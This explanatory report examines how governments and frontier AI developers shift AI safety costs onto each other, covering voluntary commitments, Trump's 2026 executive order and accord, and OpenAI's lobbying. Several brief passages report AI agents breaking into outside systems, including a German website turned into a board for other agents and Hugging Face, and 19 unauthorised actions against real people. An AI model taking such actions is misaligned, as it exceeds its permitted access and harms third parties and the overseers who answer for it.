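# Mutual free-riding between governments and AI developers over the costs of safety

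## What does free-riding on AI safety mean?

Mutual free-riding over AI safety is the hypothesis that governments and the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence each benefit from the other's precautions, leave the other to pay for them, and end up doing less than they should. The pattern was easy to see in September 2026, when each side called on the other to act. On 9 September OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, urged the US Congress to pass mandatory safety rules for the most capable systems. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". On 29 September President Donald Trump announced that he and a group of AI executives had signed an accord of voluntary steps. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech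 firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), he praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" and promised the same day never to "stifle" the technology.

Mutual deferral is a neutral term for governments leaving safety work to companies while companies wait for governments. This behavior is observable, and free-riding is one possible explanation for it. A government may instead hold back because it believes rules would do more harm than good, and a company may wait because it cannot do the work alone.

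### Safety effort and who pays for it

Safety effort means any costly action to lower the risk from advanced AI. Companies test models for dangerous abilities before release, guard them against theft, monitor them in use, and sometimes delay or cancel them. Governments inspect, write laws and enforce them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes between contributing to a shared good by giving up resources and contributing by not doing something harmful. Safety effort includes both. Testing takes staff and computing time, while delaying a release uses few resources but means giving up revenue and perhaps the company's lead.

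The party that decides on a safety measure often doesn't pay for it. A legislature that requires outside audits uses some political capital, but the companies pay for the audits, and when a government funds safety research, the money comes from taxpayers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), an economic analysis of firms that sell AI models and firms that build products on them, compares a regulator's options. Audits and fines raise safety spending without public money, but they cut the profits from adopting AI and may slow adoption. Subsidies raise both safety spending and profits, but the regulator has to fund them. The White House accord costs the state little money, because the companies do all the work in the four layers of controls and checks that the Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* describes.

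Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models of their time, and Lehane speaks of a "handful" of them. So far they have mostly offered voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law requires them to make. The most detailed kind is the frontier safety framework, a company's published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. Mengesha (2026) explains in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that the developer sets capability levels in advance (OpenAI uses "High" and "Critical", Google DeepMind "Critical Capability Levels"), runs its own tests of each model against them, and tightens its safeguards when a model reaches one.

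### Why safety might go unpaid for

Much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on people who neither built nor bought it, a cost that economists call an externality. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) applies the term to AI by comparison with pollution and tobacco, where society bears costs that the producer does not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the incentive to prevent harm weakens further when the harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. If someone uses an AI system to make fake intimate images of a real person, the victim suffers the distress and social harm, and the developer may never hear of it. This argument rests more on economic principle than on measurement, and the 2025 edition conceded that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking.

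Lower risk also resembles a public good because it benefits everyone, including those who did nothing to reduce the risk. If one company's precautions prevent a catastrophic cyberattack, its competitors, the government and people who have never used AI benefit too. Mengesha makes this point about one part of safety, the capacity to cope when prevention fails. Many parties share the benefits, while the costs fall on whoever slows development, narrows a product's release or keeps emergency capacity on standby. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes the same point about safety research, which needs large spending up front and produces knowledge that others can use.

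Safety is only partly a public good, though. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, firms that build on an AI model bear costs when it misbehaves, so they will pay more for a safer one, and its developer can profit from making it safer. Competition among these firms generally raises safety investment further. The paper's analysis assumes that the firms are all alike and covers harm to paying customers, so it is much less reassuring about harm to other people.

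Free-riding is enjoying a benefit while leaving its cost to others. The philosopher Juvshik, in *AI Has a 'Free Rider' Problem*, illustrates it with a subway. Everyone in the city gains if all pay for it, but each resident does better by not paying, as long as most of the others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that there can be a free-rider problem without any free riding, since if nobody pays, the subway never opens. Governments and AI companies each do something, so either could in principle be free-riding on the other's partial effort. Where neither acts at all, neither is free-riding, and "mutual free-riding" only loosely describes their shared failure to produce the benefit.

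The result in both cases is underprovision, which means less safety effort than would be best for everyone affected, counting all costs and benefits. Underprovision has several possible causes, which an example with invented numbers can help distinguish. Suppose a company and a government can each carry out one safety measure for $10 million. Each measure, whoever pays for it, saves the company $6 million in expected losses, the government $7 million, and everyone else $17 million. The total benefit of each measure is $30 million, well above its cost. But neither side would save as much as it spent on its own measure, so each does better by not paying, whatever the other does. If both paid, the company would come out $2 million ahead and the government $4 million ahead. The underprovision here comes from the two sides' failure to cooperate, and a deal between them would fix it.

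Suppose instead that each measure saves the company only $2 million, the government $3 million and everyone else $25 million. Both measures are still worth having and again neither happens, so from outside this case looks the same as the first. But here the two sides would lose money even if both paid. Neither is free-riding on the other, and a deal between them would not help, because most of the benefit goes to people who would not be part of it.

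The government's $7 million in the first case represents what its officials feel directly, such as emergency spending and lost votes. A government that counted its citizens' losses as its own would count a saving of $24 million and pay at once. Much of the debate about the state's side of the problem is over how far real governments fall short of that.

### Three relations that are easy to confuse

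Most writing on free-riding in AI is about companies and their rivals. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which appeared soon after several heads of American AI firms had voiced support for slowing down, identifies the obstacle as each firm's fear that a rival may press ahead if it slows. A cautious company loses ground, while its careless rivals still benefit from any safety its caution produces.

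States have similar incentives toward one another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes countries weighing their own AI progress against safety measures that could slow it, particularly when they think other countries are not adopting comparable measures. When reporters asked about cooperating with China, Trump cited the US lead as a reason not to: "we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?"

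This report is about free-riding between a state and the companies it could regulate. This gets less attention than free-riding among companies or among countries, partly because the state is usually expected to prevent free-riding. Juvshik, for instance, discusses companies free-riding on other companies and countries on other countries, then turns to government regulation as the remedy. The hypothesis of mutual free-riding puts that remedy in doubt, because governments may be free-riding too.

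Whether a problem counts as free-riding can depend on which agents one considers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes climate change as a free-rider problem among nations that persist over time, because all of them end up worse off than if all had cut emissions. Among individuals it seems not to be one, because people who are now old and rich can pass the costs to people who are young or not yet born. Similarly, a race between companies is not evidence that any government is free-riding, nor is a government's neglect of its duty evidence that companies are.

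Rivalry among companies and among governments still contributes to free-riding between the two. A company afraid of its rivals has a reason to say that restraint is practical only if a law binds them all, and so to wait for that law. A government afraid of foreign competitors has a reason not to pass it and to rely on the companies' promises instead. In a post that reflects both fears, Lehane asks for binding rules but also warns against "driving innovation overseas". Deferral between state and company could therefore persist even if neither wished to exploit the other, because each would be responding to pressure from its own rivals.

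### How the two sides differ

A state and a company are much less alike than the members of the group in a textbook free-rider problem, such as residents of one city or fishing crews on one lake.

A frontier developer can hold back its own model, but only the state can compel its competitors to do the same. A legislature can bind every company in its territory at once, which removes the advantage a rival would gain at home, though not abroad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this remedy to Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who argued that penalties imposed by a sovereign make cooperation rational for self-interested people. It also notes that monitoring and punishment use resources, so a group that relies on enforcement gets its public good less efficiently than one that cooperates unprompted. The two kinds of deferral therefore differ, because a government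 could command the companies it relies on, while a company can only lobby the government it is waiting for.

Developers know more about their models than governments do, because they see them in training, months before anyone else, and largely decide what outsiders learn. *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, a Reuters article carried by The Business Times, reports that OpenAI's agents took over a German website in the spring and turned it into a message board for other agents, and that company officials had known for weeks and kept quiet. Mengesha argues that this sort of vagueness benefits developers because it preserves their bargaining power with regulators and competitors. But developers' own knowledge is limited too. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which favours compulsory audits, told the Associated Press in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats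 set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that as models grow more powerful, overseeing them and understanding why they act as they do are both getting harder.

Governments and AI developers also answer to different people. Governments answer to voters, and 64% of Americans in an AP-NORC poll of September 2026 thought AI was developing "too fast". That concern has not turned directly into law, and the Associated Press report citing the poll found no clear consensus in Congress, as of early December, on what a bill should contain. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a mismatch between the years or decades of steady commitment that safety cooperation takes and the much shorter timescales of political systems. Companies answer to investors. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the leaked share-sale prospectus of Anthropic,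 OpenAI's closest rival, laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned buyers of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors do not decide everything, though. Basu also reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put off his company's own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions".

Governments and AI developers also do business with each other. In an interview with Axios, *Reimagining government + business + AI* (2026), Lehane said they depend on each other because companies need light rules and contracts, and government needs AI systems. A government that buys from the companies it might regulate has more to lose by being strict with them than one that only regulates them.

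### The claim as premises and a conclusion

The hypothesis can be set out in three lines.

1. Each side's safety effort benefits the other side.
2. Each side can plausibly leave the cost of that effort to the other.
3. So both sides do too little.

The first premise is easier to accept for company effort than for state effort. A company that catches a dangerous flaw before release spares the government an emergency. Law can help companies too, by stopping careless rivals from undercutting careful ones, and Lehane argues that people and institutions will not adopt AI they don't trust. But laws also burden the companies they bind, so the premise holds for a company only if it gains more from rules on everyone than it loses by obeying them, and that will differ from one company to the next.

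The second premise depends on whether one side's effort can replace the other's. If a company's testing does most of what a public inspector would do, a government can spend less on inspection. If tests are worth little unless someone enforces their results, neither side gains by waiting for the other. A company might also rely on the state to repair harm rather than to prevent it. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* raises the possibility that governments would rescue AI companies on which critical sectors depend, and that companies expecting rescue would take more risks. It describes the evidence on that second effect as mixed.

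Free-riding is worst in large groups, where one person's refusal goes unnoticed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume on two neighbours who agree to drain a meadow. They succeed because each can see that the whole project will fail if he doesn't do his part, but a thousand people would not manage it. One national government and a handful of frontier developers look more like the two neighbours than the thousand people. Whether they cooperate depends on whether each believes the project would fail without its contribution, and a government that sees companies policing themselves may not believe this.

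Even if both premises are true, concluding that there is too little safety effort requires a view of how much would be enough. Formal models can show when two parties relying on each other leads to too little effort, but the size of the danger and the harm from delay are inputs to these models, and people disagree about both. Trump compares AI to the industrial revolution and says the race with China has no second place. Someone who shares that view could accept that each side leaves safety costs to the other and still deny that total safety effort is too low.

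## Why do governments rely on companies' promises?

In July 2023 the Biden White House announced that seven AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments. More than three years later, under a president of the other party, federal policy on the most capable models still consists mainly of promises. The promises have become more specific, but none of the main texts carries a penalty for a company that breaks it.

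### Promises from 2023 to early 2026

The seven companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They agreed to test their models before release, partly with outside experts, and to guard them against theft. Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech's voluntary AI safety commitments* quotes two looser promises, to "prioritize research on societal risks posed by AI systems" and to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. The companies meant to keep the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, so formally they were temporary. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, including IBM and Nvidia, and Apple followed in July 2024. Biden added one compulsory measure in October 2023, an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump repealed it in January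 2025.

Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The governments that signed the resulting Bletchley Declaration, 28 according to the government technology news site MeriTalk, promised to study the risks together. They also agreed that developers of unusually powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, notably by testing them. But the declaration did not require developers to test their systems, and it set up no way of checking whether they had.

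At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI of China, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the following summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would describe the level of risk the company considered intolerable and how it would stay below that level. If it could not, it would not develop or deploy the model. This promise was much more demanding than those of 2023, because keeping it might mean abandoning a product. But each company set its own threshold, and no government gained the power to act against one that missed the deadline or set its threshold too high.

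In Britain, the Labour Party's manifesto for the 2024 election promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The new Labour government repeated the aim that July in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for Parliament, but it has not introduced a bill. The language of the summit declarations had also changed by the New Delhi summit of February 2026. MeriTalk contrasts Bletchley's heavy focus on safety with the New Delhi Declaration's emphasis on "industry-led voluntary measures", a framing close to the Trump administration's position.

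### The June order and the unpublished framework

The US government took up the question again in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company limited its release. Officials drafted an executive order under which developers could give the government access to such models for up to 90 days before passing them to "other trusted partners". The White House invited the heads of the leading companies to a signing ceremony on 21 May, but Trump cancelled it a few hours before.

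On 2 June the president signed a version with a shorter window, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directs officials to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer may ask for that decision, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help choose the partners who get it next. Under another clause, none of this can be read as authorising a compulsory licence. Companies can decline to take part without penalty.

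Accounts differ on how much Trump gave up between May and June. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes the May draft as a plan for mandatory testing. But Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that the draft contained the same clause against compulsory licensing, and Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, describe it as an order that "disclaimed any mandatory authority". The draft therefore had no binding rule for Trump to drop, and the main loss was 60 days of optional access.

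The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. In early July, Stan (2026), in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*, relayed a Financial Times report that officials and companies were negotiating benchmarks, timelines and rules on who could use new models in the United States and abroad. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others accepted a framework at the White House on 4 August, but the administration decided not to publish it. According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, it reportedly covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a "national-security risk". A person familiar with the briefing told her that officials had not clearly defined either term. The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and which,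 Nolan notes, include the Chinese models that worry Washington most.

### The accord of 29 September 2026

Over the summer several developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. On 29 September Trump signed the accord with six executives: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. The accord is formally called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

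The accord has four steps but no dates. The administration's AI task force adopted its charter in October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), and its members met the companies on 3 December to set dates. CNA (2026) published the White House's statement of what they agreed.

| Step | What the companies promised | Date set on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they act as intended, and keep them out of systems they should not enter | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
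| Internal team | Monitor model safety from inside the company | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Review the reports of the internal and external auditors | "Aim to" meet by 31 January 2027 |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor's judgement that the meeting "adds heft" to an accord that Semafor still calls nonbinding. The deadlines make part of the accord easier to check, because by New Year a company will either have hired an auditor or not. "Minimum internal standards" are harder to judge from outside, since the companies appear to be free to write their own. The accord may also change less than its four steps suggest because, according to the AP, the companies were already taking some of these measures or had promised them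 before.

Duball found no enforcement mechanism in the announcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and argued that it would hold because "their companies are at stake" if something goes wrong and because the companies would be "policing each other", as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. But a company's stake covers only the harm that comes back to it. Companies also have little means of policing each other, since none of the four steps lets one developer inspect another's models.

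The accord includes the line "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations," but it sets no date for doing so and doesn't describe what would trigger it.

### The reasons, one by one

A government can have good reasons to let companies do safety work. One test of a reason is whether the imaginary government described earlier, which counts its citizens' losses as its own, would also act on it. A reason that passes supports sensible delegation, while one that has force only because other people suffer the harm is a reason to leave the losses to them.

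Trump gave a technical explanation on the day of the accord, telling reporters, "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." Developers do know their models best, so it makes sense for them to run the first tests. But the government is more capable than this implies. Trump's own June order relies on the NSA to judge models' hacking abilities. OpenAI, which wants a federal safety scheme, lists things the government has that no company can replicate, including classified intelligence, secure computing environments and expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear defence. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI in July 2026 and recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to Nolan. Governments can also buy expertise. A shortage of it justifies leaving the first round of testing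 to companies, but a state that goes on without inspectors because they are expensive leaves the public to bear the consequences of its ignorance.

Speed is a stronger reason, at least at the start. Trump ordered a voluntary framework on 2 June and the companies accepted one nine weeks later, far quicker than most legislation. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, argued that the technology moves too fast for lawmakers and that advances had "rendered obsolete" an earlier report by the House's own AI task force. A government that cares about safety might well begin with promises for this reason, but it would find it harder to justify staying with them. The commitments of 2023 were supposed to last until regulation replaced them, and three years later the accord put regulation off again. Some parts of a law would also stay current as models improve. A legislature could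 give an agency the power to see test results and punish false ones, and let the agency update the tests.

Legislatures often cannot agree, and a president may turn to promises because nothing else is available. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, suggested to Tech Brew in 2023 that the Biden White House felt "stymied by the split Congress". Johnson similarly called consensus "elusive" in 2026. Deadlock is a reasonable excuse for a president who wants a law and cannot get one, but it doesn't fit Trump so well, since Duball reports that he continues to oppose federal legislation. He did propose a national legislative framework in March 2026, but its main topics, as listed in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), included children, creators, free speech and jobs, but not testing frontier models. Deadlock explains even less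 in Britain, where Labour won a majority of more than 150 seats in 2024 and still has not introduced the bill it promised.

In May, Trump gave China as his reason for cancelling the signing. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* reports that he didn't want to do anything that might threaten America's lead. A government that cared about every citizen could make the same choice if it believed that falling behind China would hurt them more than a badly tested model would. Whether that is true is one of the main disagreements in AI policy, and the record of promises doesn't settle it.

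The argument about China is weaker as a reason to make the rules voluntary, though. A 30-day review delays a company by 30 days whether it is optional or compulsory. A voluntary review saves time only for companies that refuse it, and those may be the ones whose models most need checking. There are other objections to compulsory review. The Next Web reports that companies feared a precedent for government "gatekeeping", and a compulsory scheme would probably bring more paperwork and legal risk. But these objections support a light, well-designed rule at least as much as they support having no rule.

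Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws is evidence against the idea that Washington is simply free-riding. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes these laws as an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime". The order created a task force to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. If the federal government only wanted someone else to pay for oversight, it would have had good reason to leave the states alone, since state inspectors would have cost it nothing. Its effort to stop the state laws suggests that it either believes the rules do harm or wants to please the companies that would have to follow them.

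Lobbying makes the second possibility hard to dismiss. Semafor reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Musk, Zuckerberg and David Sacks, an investor who had been Trump's AI adviser until March, persuaded the White House to call off the May order. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, some industry officials had wanted the 90-day window cut to 14 days, and the signed order set it at 30. Unless the companies gave it good reasons, a government that shortens its review at their request is leaving the risk to the public.

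The evidence on lobbying is limited because most of it comes from unnamed sources and the companies disagreed among themselves. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had favoured the voluntary vetting. Trump may also have needed little persuading. *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the signing fell through mainly because he "just hates regulation". The opponents fought a scheme they could have ignored, which suggests they expected it to become compulsory in practice. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, had the same worry and called the June order's voluntary character a "continuing fiction".

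The last reason is that promises save officials trouble. The Next Web read the June order as giving the administration "a policy document it can reference when asked about AI oversight" while avoiding a fight with an industry whose leaders were among its most visible supporters. Bender had said much the same of the Biden commitments: "They want to look like they're doing something". This is the clearest case of leaving a burden to others, because a promise that saves officials trouble does no less harm to the public if it fails.

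Still, the government did spend money on safety. The June order gave federal agencies 30 days to strengthen the defences of their own networks and to set up a clearinghouse, run with industry, for finding and fixing software flaws. It also told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools. The government took on the work of defending against dangerous models but let developers decide whether anyone in government would examine those models before release. It therefore seems to have been willing to pay for safety but reluctant to impose it on the industry, since a government that wanted only to save money would not have taken on the defensive work.

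### The dispute over promises

Defenders of promises say promises are quick to make and easy to change. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, told the AP that the accord balances regulation with the freedom innovation needs, and that innovation includes work on making models safer. Zuckerberg presented the accord as a first step, saying after the meeting, "The idea is that this isn't the only thing we will ever do." The Next Web doubts the June order but concedes that the bodies it created could be strengthened later.

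Since 2023, critics have objected that the commitments are vague and that nobody checks whether the companies comply. Bender thought the first commitments might be vague because that was what the companies were willing to accept. Brandie Nonnecke, who directed a technology policy centre at the University of California, Berkeley, said the companies wanted to help write "the test by which they will be graded". According to Zuckerberg, the company leaders drafted the principles in the 2026 accord themselves. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the AP he was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing", citing the hacking incidents of the previous months.

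Flexibility and vagueness are hard to separate, because a text is easy to adapt when it leaves its terms open. The important questions are who defines those terms later and whether anyone else can see the result. The August framework does badly by this standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for enforceable AI rules, objected that a rulebook "doesn't work" if only the companies know its contents. Thierer, who wants less regulation, was just as unhappy with the framework and saw a "de facto licensing regime" negotiated in private. Keeping the hacking tests secret has a plausible security rationale, since publishing them could help attackers. It is harder to find a security reason for hiding the general criteria that decide which models the framework covers.

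The accord partly answers the objection about checking, because an outside auditor is supposed to test whether each company's controls work. This is its main advance on the promises of 2023, which had no comparable check. But each company hires its own auditor, and the auditor's reports go to a committee of the company's board. The dates the White House announced in December include no deadline for showing those reports to the government or the public.

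## Why do companies ask to be regulated?

Some of the companies that signed the White House accord have also asked for laws to bind them. Sam Altman asked Congress in May 2023 for an agency to license AI and for independent audits, according to Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era*. OpenAI called for binding rules again in September 2026. In between, it asked the federal government to protect it from state laws.

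The sincerity of these requests matters for the free-riding hypothesis. If a company wants a law and can't get one, the state is the one holding back. If the company asks only for laws it doesn't think will pass, it may be using the requests to put off its own safety work.

### What each motive predicts

A company's leaders may ask for regulation because they are afraid of what they are building. They may also want their rivals to follow the same rules. Suppose one developer delays a model for two months of testing while its rivals release theirs. It loses customers to them, perhaps permanently. If a law makes every developer wait two months, each still loses some revenue, but none loses customers to a less careful rival.

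A company can also use regulation against its rivals. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman argued in 1983 that a company can profit from something that raises its own costs, as long as it raises the market price by more than the company's cost per unit. This can happen when rivals' costs rise more. Suppose an audit rule cost every AI developer $5 million a year. That would be 0.05% of revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion, but half of revenue for a start-up with sales of $10 million. The start-up would have to raise its prices or close, and the large company could then charge more or pick up the start-up's customers.

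Companies also have more ordinary reasons to ask for regulation. A company subject to many different state laws may want a single federal law to replace them, and a company facing public criticism may want to look responsible.

| Motive | Laws the company should support | What it should do before a law passes |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of the risk | Strict rules from any legislature able to pass them | Take costly precautions, though perhaps not ones that hand the market to a rival |
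| Level field | Rules that cover every serious competitor | Hold off on measures that would cost it ground |
| Raising rivals' costs | Rules with high fixed costs and no exemption for small firms | Put the required systems in place early |
| One law instead of many | A federal law that overrides state laws | Oppose state bills, or push them towards one model |
| Reputation | Popular rules close to what it already does | Announce visible measures, above all after an accident |

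Several of these can be true of one company at once, and its executives may not agree with each other.

### How companies treated actual bills

When Altman was setting up OpenAI in 2015, he wrote that it would "aggressively support all regulations". The pseudonymous critic jeanne-s quotes this line before listing many cases in which OpenAI did not. In 2022, while the European Union was working on its AI Act, the company lobbied against strict requirements for general-purpose systems, arguing that GPT-3, its best model at the time, was not high-risk. It also threatened to leave the European market unless lawmakers softened the text.

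In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety tests of frontier models and let the state's attorney general sue developers that broke the rules when their systems posed a real threat. OpenAI lobbied Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, saying that regulation belonged at the federal level. Google and Meta also opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not endorse it. Newsom vetoed the bill.

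California tried again in 2025 with SB 53, a lighter law focused on disclosure. Anthropic endorsed it before the legislature's final vote. OpenAI now lists SB 53 among the laws it has supported, but in August 2025 it urged Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with a federal agency. The code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it that summer, and Meta refused.

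OpenAI's preference for federal law explains its stance on the California bills fairly well, but not its stance on the AI Act, which was a single law for the whole EU. jeanne-s argues that the company's position can never be proved wrong, since the right proposal "is always somewhere else". The site makes a one-sided case against OpenAI and was written before the company published detailed federal proposals in June 2026. But OpenAI objected to both California bills and the AI Act while they could still be changed or stopped, which is when a company's view of a bill matters most.

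### OpenAI's requests in 2025

In March 2025 Lehane told Axios that there had been "a pretty significant vibe shift" on AI and that perhaps the biggest risk was missing out on the opportunity. OpenAI's memo to the White House asked for federal preemption, in which a federal rule overrides state laws on the same matter. Under Lehane's plan, companies could volunteer their models for federal testing in return for protection from liability under dozens of state AI laws.

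Lehane (2025) repeated the offer in October in a letter to the White House science office. Three of its four parts covered manufacturing, energy and workers. In the fourth, he proposed that Congress override state laws on frontier safety for any company that partnered voluntarily with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models. He wrote that federal rules "should not outpace consensus-based standards" and that CAISI should help guard against burdensome international regulations. A company that took this deal would have escaped binding state duties by agreeing to tests, and the letter proposed no consequence if its models did badly in them.

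The one-law motive predicts this. It is very hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 2023 call for a licensing agency, unless the company's leaders had become much less worried since. Lehane suggested they had, telling Axios that companies like his had "gotten pretty comfortable" with how they released their models.

### The blueprint and the September statement

OpenAI's position changed substantially in 2026. Its blueprint *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June, proposed that Congress build on the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Developers would have to assess severe risks, publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and hire an outside auditor every year. Once CAISI had enough staff and skill, the most capable models would also have to undergo its tests before public release.

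Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI could recommend changes to a model but not block its release, and if it missed its deadline the developer could go ahead without penalty. Congress would also override state laws on the same risks. Eight days later Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could stop or reverse a release, according to an analysis of OpenAI's plan by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank.

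In July, OpenAI was still urging states to limit their oversight of AI. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) said they should stick to safety frameworks, incident reports and audits, and avoid "mission creep" into highly technical reviews that federal experts could do better.

In the statement of 9 September, Lehane went further, asking Congress to pass rules before it adjourned for the year and to base them on what a model can do. He repeated most of the blueprint's list and added a call for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. He said OpenAI expected to support bills that were not exactly what it would have written.

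He also endorsed four California bills that the legislature had already passed:

- SB 813 would let the state designate independent organisations to assess AI risks.
- AB 1405 would set rules for AI auditors.
- SB 1119 would require age checks, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots that children use.
- AB 1864 would make companies that sell synthetic genes follow federal screening standards.

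"Some of these bills we did not endorse in the past," Lehane wrote, explaining that OpenAI had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that the company had gone further and lobbied against some of them.

The endorsements were real, but OpenAI gave up fairly little by making them. AB 1405 mostly burdens auditors, and AB 1864 burdens gene-synthesis firms. SB 1119 falls most directly on products like ChatGPT, but Lehane notes that OpenAI had already built parental controls and other protections for teenagers. The endorsement of SB 813 is the most telling of the four, because OpenAI still preferred federal assessments and had told the states only two months earlier to leave technical reviews alone. By September, the only decision left on any of the bills was whether Newsom would sign. OpenAI's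 support could still have some influence then, because the company had helped persuade him to veto SB 1047.

Lehane also promised to work with other laboratories on safety standards "with or without government support", starting with monitoring models for behaviour that breaks human instructions. He said such standards would complement binding law rather than replace it. But OpenAI can't do all of this without government, because competitors who agree on when to slow down risk breaking antitrust law. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent part of the summer lobbying for antitrust protection so that competitors could share information.

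OpenAI says it changed its position between 2025 and September 2026 because the models had changed. But its agents had also broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July; an Anthropic researcher had publicly quit, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives"; and an election was eight weeks away. Fear and concern for reputation could both explain a change at that time, so the timing doesn't show which was responsible.

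### Where the money went

Lobbying budgets have grown fast, but they show little about why companies lobby. Anthropic spent $360,000 on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2025 and $1.56 million in the same quarter of 2026 (Fortune, 2026). By the third quarter it was spending $2.11 million to OpenAI's $1.53 million, according to filings cited by Infobae. Meta spent $5.9 million in that quarter, the most of any big technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $16.62 million in 2025 (Raw Story). These totals cover everything from chip exports to child safety, and a company pressing for a strict law can list the same subject in its filings as one trying to defeat it.

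Election spending is easier to interpret because the groups involved took sides. Leading the Future, a network of political committees launched in August 2025, wants light federal regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave it $25 million. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that the network spent $8 million opposing Alex Bores, the architect of New York's frontier safety law, in a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026. That month, OpenAI published a blueprint presenting the law as a model for the country.

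Brockman gave the money himself, so the gift doesn't prove what OpenAI wanted. He dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected. Still, a lawmaker considering the company's blueprint that June had reason to wonder whether the blueprint or the donation better reflected OpenAI's position.

Anthropic's side spent more. Public First, a rival network that favours stricter rules, put over $63 million into the midterms, including $15 million for Bores. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company also gave millions to a nonprofit linked to the network, on condition that none of the money went on elections. So Anthropic's spending is more consistent with its public position than the spending of OpenAI's president is with OpenAI's.

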